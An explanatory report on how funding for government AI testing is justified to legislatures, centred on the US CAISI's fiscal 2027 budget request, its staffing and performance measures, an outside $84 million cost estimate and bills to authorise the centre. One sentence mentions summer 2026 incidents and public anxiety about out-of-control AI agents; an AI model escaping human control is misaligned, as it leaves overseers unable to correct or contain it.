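# How safety-motivated funding requests for AI are justified to legislatures

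## How a legislature decides on a funding request

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI systems, and some have passed laws that place safety duties on the companies that build them. The UK has its AI Security Institute, the US has a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, and the European Union has an AI Office that enforces part of the EU's AI Act. These bodies all need money for staff and computing time, and a legislature has to approve it.

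The legislators who decide are rarely specialists. In Washington, the Senate and House subcommittees that fund AI testing also fund federal prisons, weather satellites, the 2030 census and NASA. Their members see how many positions an agency wants, what they will cost and perhaps how many reports the agency expects to publish, but they seldom see an estimate of how much the money would reduce the danger.

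### One request on its way through Congress

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US testing centre. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and another renaming in 2026 changed its initials to CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. For fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to about $28 million.

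NIST starts work on a request at least a year before the money could arrive. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists two reviews that take place before Congress sees the request. The Commerce Department first aligns it with the department's own priorities and the administration's, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then aligns it with the administration's priorities again. An agency that worries mainly about dangerous AI capabilities therefore has good reason to describe its work in the terms used by whichever administration is in office.

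The President then sends Congress a budget for the whole government. The legal deadline is the first Monday in February, but presidents often miss it, and the 2027 budget came out in April. Each agency follows with a budget justification, which explains its request in detail and accounts for the previous year's money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* opens with organisation charts, an executive summary and a list of programme increases, decreases and terminations. It later covers "adjustments to base", which are changes in the cost of work already under way.

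The request then goes to the Appropriations Committees of the House and the Senate. Each committee divides its work among twelve subcommittees, one for each annual spending bill (Saturno and Lynch, 2022, *The Appropriations Process*). A subcommittee reads the justifications, usually questions agency officials at a hearing, and takes requests from other members of Congress, which may be for programme funding, particular wording, or a project in the member's state or district. The chair then presents a draft bill, which members amend and vote on in a session called a markup. The full committee holds its own markup before the bill goes to the floor.

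NIST is funded through the bill for commerce, justice and science. The House Appropriations Committee's summary for the subcommittee markup, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* (2026), is dated 29 April, the same month the budget arrived, and puts the bill's total at $77.3 billion. The increase for CAISI is about 0.02 per cent of that, so members will probably pay it little attention. Two weeks later the full committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026).

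A centre as small as CAISI has no account of its own, so its budget may not appear in the statute. Congress generally gives each account a lump sum and uses the report that accompanies the bill to explain how it wants the agency to divide the money. Saturno and Lynch point out that this report language does not bind the agency unless Congress incorporates it into the law by reference, but that agencies tend to heed it anyway.

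Appropriators do more than accept or trim what the President proposes. The table draws on the June slides and on the March edition by Gates and Szakal.

| NIST, $ million | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Projects that members of Congress chose | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
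| NIST total, including other items | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

For 2026, Congress more than doubled the total the White House had proposed, mostly by adding local projects and saving a programme for small manufacturers. The House committee's 2027 bill follows the same pattern and gives the laboratories slightly less than the administration wanted. CAISI is funded from the laboratory money, so under that bill a full increase for CAISI would have to come out of money for other research.

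After both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it, several steps remain before the agency receives its funds. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) shows these steps for NIST in a flow chart: NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and OMB review it, and Congress approves it.

### An authorised sum is not money in hand

When an AI bill includes millions for testing, it usually authorises the sum, though news reports often say the bill "provides" it. An authorisation creates a programme and may state how much Congress can later spend on it; an appropriation provides the money for a given year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces the separation to House rules of 1837 and Senate rules of 1850. The House had complained that arguments over policy were holding up its spending bills.

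An authorised figure works as a recommendation from the committee that wrote the law, and under the rules of both chambers it can serve as a ceiling on later appropriations. But Congress may fund the programme at a lower level or not at all, even where the authorising law specifies "not less than" a certain amount. If Congress appropriates money for a programme that it never authorised, or whose authorisation has run out, the agency can normally still spend the money.

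When Congress gives an agency a duty but does not fund it, the duty remains in force, as Saturno explains, and the agency generally cannot use money meant for other purposes to carry it out. A law could therefore require an agency to test AI systems while leaving it unable to hire anyone to do so.

### What a continuing resolution does to an increase

Congress seldom finishes its spending bills by 1 October, so it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) counts only three fiscal years since 1977 without one. From 1998 to 2025, agencies operated under these laws for an average of 118 days a year before Congress settled the full-year budget.

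A continuing resolution typically provides last year's funding multiplied by the fraction of the year that the resolution covers. The one for 2027 runs from 1 October to 11 December, or 72 days. If NIST applied the same rate to CAISI, the centre would have about $2.2 million for that period, compared with $5.5 million under the requested budget. Resolutions also usually bar agencies from starting activities that had no funding the year before. Expanding an existing team may not count as a new activity, but the resolution would still provide no extra money for it.

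A continuing resolution benefits agencies that the administration wanted to cut. NASA, for example, keeps its 2026 level of $24.4 billion although the administration had asked for $18.8 billion (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). NIST's laboratories also benefit, but CAISI does not, because it is one of the few parts of NIST for which the administration wanted more.

Congress can give a programme more than the standard rate by writing an exception, which budget staff call an anomaly. An agency needs a powerful sponsor to get one. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) lists extra defence funding, the Golden Dome missile-defence project and wildfire suppression among the exceptions the White House sought for the next stopgap.

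In late November 2026 the 2027 request was still stuck at this stage. The House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The Senate's version of the bill that funds NIST existed only as a committee draft. Trapnell thought another continuing resolution was the most likely outcome, and the administration reportedly favoured an end date of 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Four times since 2007, most recently for 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution in place of most or all of the regular bills. Another full-year resolution would eliminate CAISI's increase for 2027 unless Congress wrote in an exception.

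### The same decision in London, Brussels and the US states

In the UK, departments negotiate their budgets with the Treasury long before Parliament votes on them. The Treasury sets each department's spending limits for several years in a spending review, with separate limits for day-to-day and capital spending. Every year the government then puts Estimates, the departments' detailed requests, to the House of Commons. Members may vote to reduce an Estimate but not to raise one, and in practice they approve what the government proposes. An official who wants money for AI testing therefore has to persuade a department and the Treasury.

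The European Commission attaches a financial statement to any proposed law that would draw on the EU budget, setting out the posts and spending it expects each year. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then negotiate the law. Once they adopt it, the money must still be approved in the annual budget, which the same two institutions agree within the ceilings of a multiannual financial framework. Like a US authorisation, the financial statement is a plan that later budgets may or may not follow.

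In many US states, a bill that costs money must pass a fiscal committee after a policy committee has approved its aims. Staff write a short analysis of what the bill would cost state agencies. California's Appropriations committees place bills above a cost threshold on a "suspense file" and decide on all of them at a single hearing, with little or no discussion of each bill. A safety bill can fail at this stage even if no one has argued that it wouldn't make people safer.

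### Why the cost has a figure and the benefit does not

The state analysis and the EU financial statement are both fiscal estimates, which are official estimates of what a bill would cost the government and, in some systems, private parties. In Congress, the Congressional Budget Office must by law prepare one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It also looks at the costs that the bill would impose on companies and on state and local governments, but it does not normally estimate how much harm the bill would prevent.

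Some procedures do cover benefits. A 1993 US executive order requires agencies to weigh benefits against costs when they issue major regulations, and the European Commission and UK departments publish impact assessments of proposed laws. But the US order does not apply to bills in Congress, and officials writing an impact assessment may describe a benefit in words if they cannot quantify it. They often cannot quantify the benefit of AI safety, because the benefit is that an event does not happen.

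In a made-up example, the chance of a serious AI disaster is 2 per cent a year, and a testing programme cuts it to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through five years without a disaster then rises from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent. That may be well worth the money, but a committee will most likely see no disaster in those five years with or without the programme, so its members cannot tell from the outcome whether the money did any good. One way to reason without knowing how much the programme reduces risk is break-even analysis, which works out how much risk it would have to remove to be worth its cost.

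In the meantime, committees get counts of other things. An output measure counts what an agency produces, such as the number of smoke alarms a fire brigade fits in a year. An outcome measure tracks the change the agency exists to bring about, such as fewer deaths in fires. A proxy is an easily counted quantity that people use in place of the risk itself, as when a town judges its fire safety by its number of fire engines. Even a reasonable proxy can mislead, since a town may buy more engines while its buildings become more flammable. For an AI testing centre, published test reports are an output, lower expected harm is the outcome, and staff size often serves as a proxy.

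Regulators use their own proxy, the compute threshold. A model falls under a rule if its training used more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold in the EU's AI Act, for example, is 10^25 FLOP. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but the two are only loosely related.

### What agencies ask for, and how they describe it

Requests for AI safety money cover staff, operating expenses, capital and compute. Legislatures count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. Staffing and budgets do not always change together. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, shows the White House science office with a budget of about $8 million in both 2025 and 2026, but with 24 FTE in 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026.

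Operating money pays for running costs such as contracts, travel and software, and budgets often include salaries under the same heading. Capital pays for buildings and equipment. For example, NIST's construction request for 2027 includes $5.5 million to modernise lifts, equal to half of CAISI's 2026 budget. Compute, the processing power needed to run and test large models, can fall into either category. An agency that buys its own machines needs capital, while one that rents them from a cloud company needs operating money every year, so two agencies with the same computing power can present very different budgets.

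The reasons given for a request vary more than its contents do. Supporters may present AI testing as a matter of public safety (protecting people from harm), national security (finding out what hostile states or terrorists could do with a model), competitiveness, or readiness and adoption (companies and public services will take up AI faster if they can trust it). They can give several of these reasons for one request. Gates and Szakal describe the 2027 increase for CAISI as a way both to speed the global adoption of American AI and to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

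In Congress, competitiveness and national security dominate the arguments for AI funding. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked appropriators to fund NIST's work on AI testing and security to maintain the country's "edge" in the technology. The House Science Committee listed national security and "global dominance of emerging technologies" among the key questions for its hearing. The opening summary of the Senate appropriators' *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* places AI research under American competitiveness. It discusses public safety in a passage on crime and law enforcement.

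## The 2027 budget request for the US government's AI testing centre

NIST makes its case for expanding CAISI in about seven pages of its 2027 budget submission, some of which also cover quantum and biotechnology research. It asks for $16.053 million more for artificial intelligence and for 34 new positions. This is the only programme increase NIST lists. It also lists just over $1 billion in cuts and terminations, nearly two-thirds of which comes from one-off projects that members of Congress added the year before.

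In its budget request, NIST lists the pay band of every new scientist and $14,000 in extra printing spending, but does not estimate how much harm the extra testing would prevent or how likely it is to prevent any.

### What the $16 million would buy

NIST funds CAISI from its budget line for artificial intelligence, which also covers other AI research and standards work. The request would raise that line from $56.0 million in 2026 to $73.0 million in 2027. NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. It would spend another $5 million on research and on publishing evaluations of frontier models, the most capable available.

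The 34 positions fall into four pay bands. NIST uses ZP for scientists and engineers and ZA for administrators.

| Pay band | New positions | Annual salary | Titles include |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZP V | 10 | $169,279 | AI research scientist, AI evaluations scientist, senior cyber offense specialist |
| ZP IV | 20 | $143,913 | The same titles, plus data scientist, physical scientist and program manager |
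| ZA IV | 1 | $143,913 | Management and program analyst |
| ZA II | 3 | $77,771 | Administrative and technical support |

Five of the recruits would be evaluations scientists, nine would be research scientists or engineers, and two would specialise in offensive cyber work. None would have a job title in biology or chemistry, although NIST includes chemical and biological threats among its reasons for the request. The two physical scientists might cover chemistry, or CAISI might rely on contractors and other agencies.

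A full year's salary for all 34 positions comes to $4.95 million. NIST deducts a quarter of that for "lapse", because it will not have to pay people before they start, so the request has only 25 FTE for the 34 positions. A 25 per cent lapse implies an average start date of 1 January 2027, three months into the fiscal year. That looks optimistic now that CAISI is on a continuing resolution until 11 December. If the money arrived at the end of March, no recruit could work more than half the fiscal year, and the 34 positions would amount to 17 FTE at most.

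NIST also breaks down the increase by object class, the federal government's standard categories for what money buys. The table below combines some of the smaller categories.

| What the increase would buy | $ thousand | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 3,711 | 23% |
| Staff benefits | 1,372 | 9% |
| Research and development contracts | 2,963 | 18% |
| Other contracts and services | 3,047 | 19% |
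| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1,918 | 12% |
| Equipment | 1,833 | 11% |
| Grants | 829 | 5% |
| Supplies, travel, transport and printing | 380 | 2% |

Salaries and benefits come to $5.1 million, just under a third of the increase. Contracts and services make up a larger share. There is no separate row for compute, although testing large models takes a lot of it. NIST could buy machines as equipment or rent computing time under one of the contract or communications categories, so a committee cannot tell from these figures how much computing power it would be funding.

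The original table is also easy to misread. Its totals cover NIST's whole programme on emerging technologies, including quantum and biotechnology, and its 2027 figure of $222.9 million includes the AI increase but not the cuts that NIST proposes a few pages later. After those cuts, the programme would have $173.0 million, less than in 2026.

Dividing the increase by 25 gives about $642,000 per added FTE. This covers overhead and support as well as pay and benefits, which account for about $203,000. The lapse also raises the figure, because the cost of contracts and equipment is divided among 25 FTEs, although NIST intends to hire 34 people. If all 34 worked the full year and the total budget stayed the same, the cost would be about $472,000 per person.

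At $642,000 per FTE, the new staff would cost slightly less than NIST's existing AI work, which costs about $662,000 per FTE. But they would cost more than twice as much as NIST's basic measurement research, at about $247,000 per FTE under the 2027 request. A subcommittee that funds both might wonder why AI work costs so much more per FTE, and NIST does not directly explain the difference in its submission.

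### Why some pages give $27 million and others $28 million

Official figures for CAISI's total budget under the request differ by $1 million. NIST adds $16 million to an "existing base of $11 million", for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal, from the agency's budget and policy offices, described an increase from $11 million to $28 million.

The difference comes from $947,000 that NIST added to the whole AI line for inflation before it calculated the increase. According to the House Science Committee, the AI line rises by $17.0 million, which consists of that adjustment and $16.053 million for CAISI. The June slides add the full $17.0 million to CAISI's $11 million.

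The lower total, $27 million, is probably right. Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI for 2026, and NIST does not explain why its base is $11 million. But $10 million plus the $947,000 adjustment is $10.947 million, and adding $16.053 million gives exactly $27 million. If NIST's base is that $10.947 million rounded up, the slides include the adjustment twice.

NIST also wants to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing. The House Science Committee calls this money "a base of $11 million", but the existing base is a separate $11 million.

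The size of the increase depends on how 2026 funding is counted. Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government IT. A budget of $27 million would be nearly triple the first figure but less than double the second.

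### From safety to dominance

NIST says the increase would speed up AI innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It takes these aims from the President's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The more specific tasks include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese frontier models and tracking AI progress around the world. The word "safety" appears once in the pages on this programme, where NIST promises a work environment that fosters "excellence in science and safety".

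The Biden administration had described the centre quite differently. It set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

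The centre's work has changed less than the language used to describe it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core function, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, as largely the same since 2023. A supporter of AI safety could therefore back the 2027 request because of the testing and ignore the talk of dominance.

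But some of the new wording could affect what the staff do. NIST describes the $5 million for research and published evaluations as "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". It does not explain how CAISI would test for American values, or how much time that would take from testing for weapons risks. NIST also does not mention AI systems escaping human control in the request. It wrote the request before the incidents of summer 2026, and by November ABC News was reporting growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents.

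Outside supporters used much the same language as NIST. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 25 other organisations sent the letter about America's "edge" in AI to House appropriators on 21 April. They asked for funding above the 2026 level but did not mention the $27 million that NIST had just requested or any other sum, and they did not estimate the risk. They mentioned protecting the public from harm in a sentence about building trust so that innovation can continue.

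The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the safety research group FAR.AI, but also the software company Workday and a software trade association. A coalition that broad may be able to agree only on general language. Some of the safety groups may also have judged that an argument about competitiveness would be more likely to persuade this committee.

### Eight reports instead of four

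NIST offers one performance measure for the increase, the number of rapid testing and evaluation reports on frontier models that it publishes each year.

| Published reports | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In 2027, an extra $16 million would pay for four extra reports, at about $4 million each. If the extra funding stayed the same each year, CAISI would publish 31 extra reports over five years for about $80 million, lowering the average to about $2.6 million each.

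Neither figure is really the price of a report, since most of the money is for testing and CAISI does not publish all its assessments. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments, some of them on unreleased systems, according to Commerce Department figures in Tom's Hardware. If only the $5 million for research and publication counts, the four extra reports cost $1.25 million each. NIST gives no target for unpublished assessments, which may be more useful because a company can still fix a model it has not released.

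A published report makes people safer only if CAISI finds a real weakness and the developer or another agency learns of it in time and does something it would not otherwise have done. The number of published reports does not measure any of this. A report that finds a model harmless counts as much as one that leads a company to delay a release, and a private warning that gets a dangerous flaw fixed before launch is not counted. An agency under pressure to reach eight reports could also write short ones on models that are already public.

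It is unclear whether anyone acts on CAISI's findings. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to the centre. In 2026, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government used export controls to take the model offline, but the results seem to have had little influence on that decision. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents published with their 2026 models, credit the UK AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence, since the companies may not disclose flaws that CAISI reports to them, but it suggests that doubling the number of reports would not necessarily double their effect.

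NIST could have chosen a measure closer to the outcome, such as the number of serious vulnerabilities that developers fixed after a CAISI test. CAISI could still inflate that number by reporting trivial flaws, but the number would depend on developers acting on the results and would include work that CAISI cannot publish.

### CAISI stops publishing

NIST's submission reached Congress in April 2026. In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing and that Congress had been asking why since August.

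If the halt lasts through fiscal 2027, CAISI will publish no reports, with or without the increase. Its report count would be zero whether it found a dangerous flaw in every model it tested or did no work all year. In April the count was at least a rough guide to how busy the centre was, but since June it has not been. The halt also removes much of the reason for the $5 million, which NIST wanted partly for publishing evaluations.

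There may be good reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. But then the committees need another way to check the work, such as a confidential briefing or a count of completed tests, and NIST's submission offers neither.

The halt came during a struggle over who should control AI testing. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website the details of an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for testing before release, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security officials to have more say over model evaluations. Some of their colleagues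 objected that the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times.

In October, CNA carried a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

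Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or play down CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Either way, appropriators would be giving money to NIST for a team that partly answers to someone outside NIST, and they may find it harder to learn what the team does. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite having reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

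### What Congress did with the request

Congress has been allocating $10 million a year to CAISI. For 2026 it did so in the joint explanatory statement, the document in which the two chambers explain a final spending bill. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for work through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less and still followed the instructions. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill* reports that the whole bill passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15.

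The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on 13 May, some weeks before CAISI stopped publishing. The bill would give NIST's laboratories $3.8 million less than the administration requested. That would leave room for only about three-quarters of CAISI's $16 million increase, even if the House accepted all the administration's cuts to quantum, biotechnology and the other programmes, and for less if it softened them. The committee's Democrats pointed out that the bill would leave NIST research $119 million below its 2026 level. The majority's summary lists AI among the emerging technologies the committee is investing in to counter China.

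The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved much more slowly, releasing its text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, as a draft for a later markup. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) still has "June" in its date line, which suggests that the committee had planned to take up the bill five months earlier. The draft's total of $81.1 billion is $3.8 billion more than the House's, so the Senate could raise CAISI's budget with less damage to other research.

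Export controls did better than AI testing in the same bills. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology and investigates illegal shipments, including those of advanced AI chips to China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts BIS funding at $414.2 million, about 15 times what CAISI would have with its full increase. The House Appropriations Committee says its bill also raises BIS funding, to support the President's export control strategy. BIS has a much broader job, so the two budgets are not directly comparable, but BIS's need for staff is easier to explain because someone has to review each licence and follow up each suspected smuggler. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had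 approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, and that its agents spent months investigating one Singapore company, Megaspeed. NIST refers to "rapidly expanding demands" on CAISI but does not say how many models are waiting for a test.

At the start of December 2026 CAISI was still running on its 2026 funding. In late November, Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* cited the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel as saying that Congress had yet to settle the overall spending totals for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law. The bill would not itself provide any money.

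The delay may help CAISI. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, so they will write the final 2027 bill if Congress passes another short continuing resolution. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. These members may be more willing than the current majority to fund AI testing on safety grounds. But unless NIST revises its request, they will still be considering the April 2026 justification, which promises eight published reports.

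## Three prices for the same centre: $20 million, $84 million and $100 million

In 2026, Congress heard several figures for CAISI, including the administration's $27 million. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the cost at $84 million. Of these last three figures, only IFP's comes with published calculations.

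### From a list of tasks to $84 million

IFP listed the tasks that the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy that NIST also cites in its request, gave to CAISI. It sorted them into four workstreams and estimated the staff each one needs. For these estimates, it spoke to people at AI evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

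Starting with the plan's tasks is shrewd, because an administration can hardly dismiss tasks it set itself. But the plan only recommends them, as IFP acknowledges in a footnote, so Congress could fund fewer.

IFP next estimates the cost of a full-time employee. It takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the main federal pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. The multiplier is based on NIST's 2025 budget, where the ratio was 1.78. This gives about $351,000 per employee, and dividing each workstream's cost by that amount gives its number of staff.

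| Workstream | Cost, $ million | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Develop AI evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitor the AI landscape and run evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Distribute findings, shape international standards, coordinate with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| Total | 52.0 | 148 |

IFP then adds leadership and support staff, at about one for every six to ten technical staff. For 148 people that means 15 to 25 more, which brings the pay bill to between $57 million and $61 million. Overhead adds 10 per cent, raising the sum to between $63 million and $67 million. Contracts and grants add 10 per cent of that sum and compute adds 8 per cent, for a total of $74 million to $79 million.

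That is $5 million to $10 million less than IFP's published figure of "up to $84M". To reach $84 million at these rates, CAISI would need about 36 leaders and support staff, or one for every four technical staff. IFP may have counted some leadership posts separately. The total may also be a little high, because the 1.8 multiplier already includes running costs and the extra 10 per cent for overhead may count some of them twice.

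IFP also prices a "limited" CAISI at $26 million a year, which would pay for about 57 people at the same rates. This version would run basic evaluations for weapons and cyber risks and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or to help set up a centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks. The administration's $27 million request is close to the cost of this version.

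Some of the larger budget might be needed only temporarily. Nearly half of the $52 million is for developing evaluations and standards, and IFP expects many of the tests CAISI builds to last for years. IFP suggests hiring engineers early and later moving them to other work, such as running the tests. A committee could ask for a budget that falls after the first few years, but IFP gives only one annual figure.

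### What happens if the assumptions change

Every item in the calculation is a percentage of the pay bill, so the total rises or falls in proportion to the cost per person. The table starts from the published $84 million and about 184 staff and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Annual total, $ million |
|---|---|
| IFP's own figures | 84 |
| Average salary of $145,500, as for the 34 positions in NIST's request | 63 |
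| Average salary of $250,000 | 108 |
| Compute at 16 per cent instead of 8 | 90 |
| Compute at 30 per cent | 100 |
| Compute at 50 per cent | 114 |

The cost depends most on the assumed salary. IFP applies one rate to everybody, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The $108 million figure is probably an overestimate, because paying scientists more doesn't make their offices more expensive.

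The compute share is harder to defend. IFP sets it as a percentage of staff costs, but the computing power a test needs depends mostly on the model and the length of the test. IFP also notes that finding a model's full abilities takes a lot of experimentation with different set-ups. If models get more expensive to run, 184 people could need several times the $5.7 million that the formula gives them.

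NIST's request offers a rough check on IFP's total, which works out at about $456,000 per person, including overhead, contracts and compute. NIST's $16 million increase comes to about $472,000 per person if all 34 recruits work a full year. At that rate, IFP's 184 staff would cost $87 million. The two per-person figures are close, although NIST would spend a much larger share of its money on contracts. NIST's existing AI work costs $662,000 per FTE, and at that rate the same staff would cost $122 million.

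### One fighter jet, or 53 minutes of defence

IFP compares the $84 million with other spending to help non-specialists judge it. The sum is roughly the price of one F-35A fighter, excluding the cost of flying and maintaining the aircraft. It would also cover 53 minutes of defence spending, which IFP takes to be $831 billion a year, or about $95 million an hour.

These comparisons show a committee that the country can afford the centre, but they don't help the committee choose a budget, since $20 million and $200 million also look tiny beside $831 billion. An F-35 is bought once, but CAISI needs funding every year, so ten years of CAISI at this level would cost as much as ten jets. The commerce, justice and science subcommittee also can't cancel a jet to pay for AI testing, because a different subcommittee funds defence.

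IFP's comparison with another part of NIST is less striking but more useful to members of Congress, because CAISI would compete with NIST's other laboratory research for money. The $84 million is less than half the budget of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which draws on the same account as CAISI. It is also about a tenth of what Congress gave all NIST's laboratory programmes in 2026.

IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to AI evaluation as the UK does. This makes $84 million look modest and may shame some members into paying more. But the cost of testing a model for biological risks does not rise with the size of the government. At IFP's rates, $850 million would pay for nearly 1,900 people, ten times as many as it thinks CAISI needs. A better argument for scaling up is that a larger country has more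 people and property to protect, but that would call for a comparison by population or national income.

IFP calls the $84 million "an exceptional return on investment" for national security, but it estimates only the cost. Calculating a return would also require estimating how much harm CAISI would prevent, and none of the four comparisons depends on whether CAISI's tests prevent any.

### What the bills would authorise

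CAISI has no authorising law. The executive branch created it, and Congress has funded it through annual spending bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, wants to make it permanent. He told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to set up a new agency for the same work, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

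His bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The law would expire five years after enactment, so if the President signed it in December 2026, it would lapse about two months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money.

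Twenty million dollars is twice what Congress allocated to CAISI for 2026, but less than both the administration's request and IFP's limited version. Since an authorised sum can act as a ceiling, a bill meant to strengthen CAISI could give opponents a reason to keep the centre's funding below $27 million.

The $100 million figure comes from a much larger proposal, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (2026). *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It does not show how they arrived at the sum, but bills rarely do.

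The two proposals differ more in the centre's duties than in its funding. H.R. 9363 lists seven duties for the centre's director, while the June draft lists 27. The draft's duties include licensing the private auditors who would check AI developers and referring violations to the Attorney General, but also listing priority occupations for job training and examining how AI could help the government combat fraud. The draft reserves none of the $100 million for testing dangerous capabilities.

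The draft would also let the centre charge fees to the auditors and to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The centre could spend the fees without an appropriation, so a continuing resolution would not hold them back. But it would first have to set the fees through a formal rule, which takes time, and it would then depend partly on money from companies it oversees. The draft reduces that risk a little by capping the fees at the centre's costs.

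Two other bills are less specific about funding. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) proposes $10 million for fiscal 2027 and nothing for later years, although the centre would have legal authority for six years. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Young and Cantwell, 2026) lists 17 functions for the centre but specifies no amount in the section that creates it.

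| Proposal | Authorised for the centre | Fiscal years | Law expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu's bill | $10 million | 2027 | 6 years |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | 5 years |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | 3 years |
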